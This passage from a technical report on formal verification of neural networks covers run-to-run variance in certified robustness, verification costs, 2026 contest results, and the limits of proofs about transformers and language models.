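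| ε | Average certified share | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |

The standard deviation of natural accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the certified share had a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest claimed improvement was 9.85 points, so they find such results unconvincing.

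That comparison goes too far, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss, and networks trained for certification may vary much less. Mao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.37 points over three MTL-IBP networks. The choice of ε also makes the variation look larger. The average certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the ε the networks can withstand.

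The experiment is still a good reason to train several networks before crediting a method with an improvement of one or two points. It also casts some doubt on training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao divided their test images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars task. With only 50 images in each half, chance may explain much of that weak correlation.

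### Hours of computing

IBP training adds relatively little time. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that it took about twice as long as ordinary training, close to what Gowal and colleagues measured on a small network. SABR and MTL-IBP take longer because they also run an attack on every batch. Searching for good hyperparameters multiplies the training time. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, allowed 300 training runs for each method in each setting.

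Verification can take even longer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN took 1,311 hours on the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours (about 66 days) on the SABR networks.

| Method | Limit of 1,000 seconds | Limit of 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 1,311 hours | 208 hours |
| SABR | 1,585 hours | 227 hours |

The shorter limit cut the time by a factor of six to seven without changing the final fronts. On TinyImageNet, this required a limit of 250 seconds.

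Most of the time saved by a shorter limit comes from images on which the verifier times out. For the six certified networks in the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues list 2,994 timeouts in 60,000 attempts. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts took about 832 hours. A limit of 100 seconds would have cut this to 83 hours but lost some proofs that take longer.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that are cheap to verify instead of extending time limits to gain a few more certificates.

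### Certified networks in the 2026 contest

The contest included 60 difficult problems based on those six networks. For each network, the organisers chose two problems that α,β-CROWN had solved in under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The contest allowed six hours for the whole set, an average of six minutes per problem.

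| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 57 |

The best tool left more than a third of the problems undecided, but the problems in this set were much harder than average. α,β-CROWN had settled 95 per cent of cases on the full test sets. Almost all the difficulty lies in the proofs. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, refuted as many problems as the winner but proved none.

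A verifier can rank high overall and still do poorly on these networks. PyRAT came third in the contest but proved fewer than a quarter as many of these problems as α,β-CROWN.

### How far do proofs scale?

Other problem sets from the contest show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. These are the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
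|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
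| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lattice networks are easy to verify despite their size because they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller than VGG16, but no tool proved anything about them. These networks replace many values with +1 or −1, so a tiny change can make an internal value jump from one to the other.

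VGG16 is the largest network in the contest with a certificate. Its 18 proofs are for full-size ImageNet photographs, but the permitted changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values, so some proofs cover far less than the usual box around an image. Eighteen selected problems are also not enough to give a certified accuracy for ImageNet. De Palma's distilled network provides a more representative figure, with 14.12 per cent certified accuracy on the low-resolution ImageNet64 at ε = 1/255.

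Deshmukh and colleagues report proofs for a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo logistics for the Airbus Beluga. They tested ten planning problems with input changes of up to 5 per cent, and the verifier proved four and refuted six. This result needs independent confirmation. In the same paper, the certified accuracy of an IBP-trained MNIST network rises from 18 per cent at ε = 0.01 to 78 per cent at ε = 0.08. Certified accuracy should not rise with ε, because a proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one.

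A verifier can also have a high success rate on problems that cover only very small regions. In a contest benchmark on indoor object recognition, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems and proved 93 of them. The problems allow only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The proofs are valid for these movements, but a robot's camera moves much further.

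### What has been proved about transformers

Transformers are the usual architecture for language models and, increasingly, for image classifiers. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the two vision transformers in the contest have fewer than 80,000 and only two or three layers. Their developers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with the simpler batch normalisation. The two networks correctly classify about 60 per cent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images.

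Each problem is to prove that an image's classification stays correct when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images (61.5 per cent), within 100 seconds each. This percentage isn't an estimate of certified accuracy, because the benchmark excludes images that a simple bound can certify and images that a PGD attack can break. The claim that ACT proved all 200 remains unconfirmed.

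### What has been proved about language models

By late 2026, the proofs about language cover three rather different kinds of property.

The first kind is robustness to a specified set of changes. Jia et al. and Huang et al. proved that small text classifiers give the same answer under every permitted combination of word or letter substitutions.

Another kind is about regions of sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent whole sentences. The contest's safeNLP benchmark uses two small classifiers, one that recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is human and one that deals with medical queries. The benchmark's developers changed letters and words in each original sentence, and used the language model Vicuna to rephrase it. A second language model, Sentence-BERT, converted all the versions into embeddings. The region is the smallest 30-dimensional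 box that contains them.

The property to prove is that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the right class everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT or rephrasings whose embeddings fall outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

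The third kind is about the probability of what a language model generates. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a 2025 verifier, BEAVER, that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a prefix-closed constraint. A constraint is prefix-closed if, whenever a text satisfies it, every prefix of that text does too. "Contains no digits" is an example, because once a digit appears, no continuation can remove it.

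Suppose a verifier explores a language model's possible outputs for one prompt to bound the probability that the output contains no digits. It finds finished texts without digits that have a total probability of 0.70, and partial texts with a digit that have a total probability of 0.05. It has not finished exploring the texts that make up the remaining 0.25. The probability of an output without digits is therefore between 0.70 and 0.95, and further exploration can only narrow that range. This is a proof about a real language model's output, but it covers only that prompt and that constraint, so the range may not hold if the user rewords the prompt.

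*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. PCTL is a logic for stating how probable events in a sequence are, such as "the text mentions a price within 20 words with probability below 0.01". Researchers are also trying to extend abstractions to larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint whose title describes it as a step towards an abstraction for large GPT models.

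None of these results proves that a general-purpose chatbot will refuse a harmful request however someone phrases it.

### What stands in the way

**Accumulated looseness** in the bounds is one obstacle. Attention in a transformer multiplies uncertain values by uncertain weights, and a simple abstraction such as intervals does not track how they depend on each other. Suppose attention averages two values that are both exactly 10, using weights that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and add up to 1. The result is always 10, but intervals give a range from 8 to 12. If every layer made the bounds 20 per cent too wide, after 32 layers they would be about 340 times as wide as they should be.

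Splitting can remove some of this looseness, but a larger network has many more places to split. Training can also tighten the bounds, as it does for small image classifiers. A large language model trained this way would probably lose many of its abilities, since even much simpler networks lose a lot of natural accuracy.

**Discrete inputs and outputs** also make verification harder, because a box around word vectors contains extra points that match no word, and generated text adds branches. When the bounds allow two next words, the verifier has to track both, because each changes what follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens. BEAVER's approach can still work if a few outputs carry most of the probability, but it is less informative when the probability is spread over many.

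Defining which requests have the same meaning is the hardest obstacle, because better bounds alone will not overcome it. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words, while adding "not" can reverse a request. No simple region is known that contains every rewording and nothing else. In safeNLP, the region is a box drawn around generated examples, which makes the problem precise but does not show how many real rewordings fall outside the box.

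### Is certification impractical?

A developer who needs a large, useful image classifier today has little reason to choose certified training at ε = 8/255. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that ε is about 35 per cent and has hardly improved since 2021, while natural accuracy remains below 60 per cent. Adversarial training scales to much larger networks and is far more accurate on both ordinary and attacked images.

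The case is weaker for small ε, where tuning still improves results. One MTL-IBP network in the 2026 contest has 83.54 per cent natural accuracy and 66.04 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. These accuracies may be acceptable if changes of two brightness levels are a real concern and a person can handle the uncertified images.

Small controllers can now be verified quickly. When Katz and colleagues first verified the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in 2017, some properties took days to check and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of just under two minutes per problem. These proofs cover whole ranges of flight conditions, so engineers can complete them before deployment and don't need a new one for every input. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because they identify conditions in which a network breaks its specification.

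Control problems suit verification because the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The contest's cersyve benchmark, for example, has between two and six inputs, such as positions and speeds. The task is to determine whether a safety condition holds throughout a bounded set of states and whether a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Industrial predictors can also be tractable. Seven tools settled all 62 problems about networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components.

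Even these proofs depend on assumptions about the physical system. In the quadrotor benchmark, a second neural network approximates the aircraft's dynamics, so the 68 proofs establish stability only for that approximation. Engineers still have to show that it is close enough to the real aircraft.
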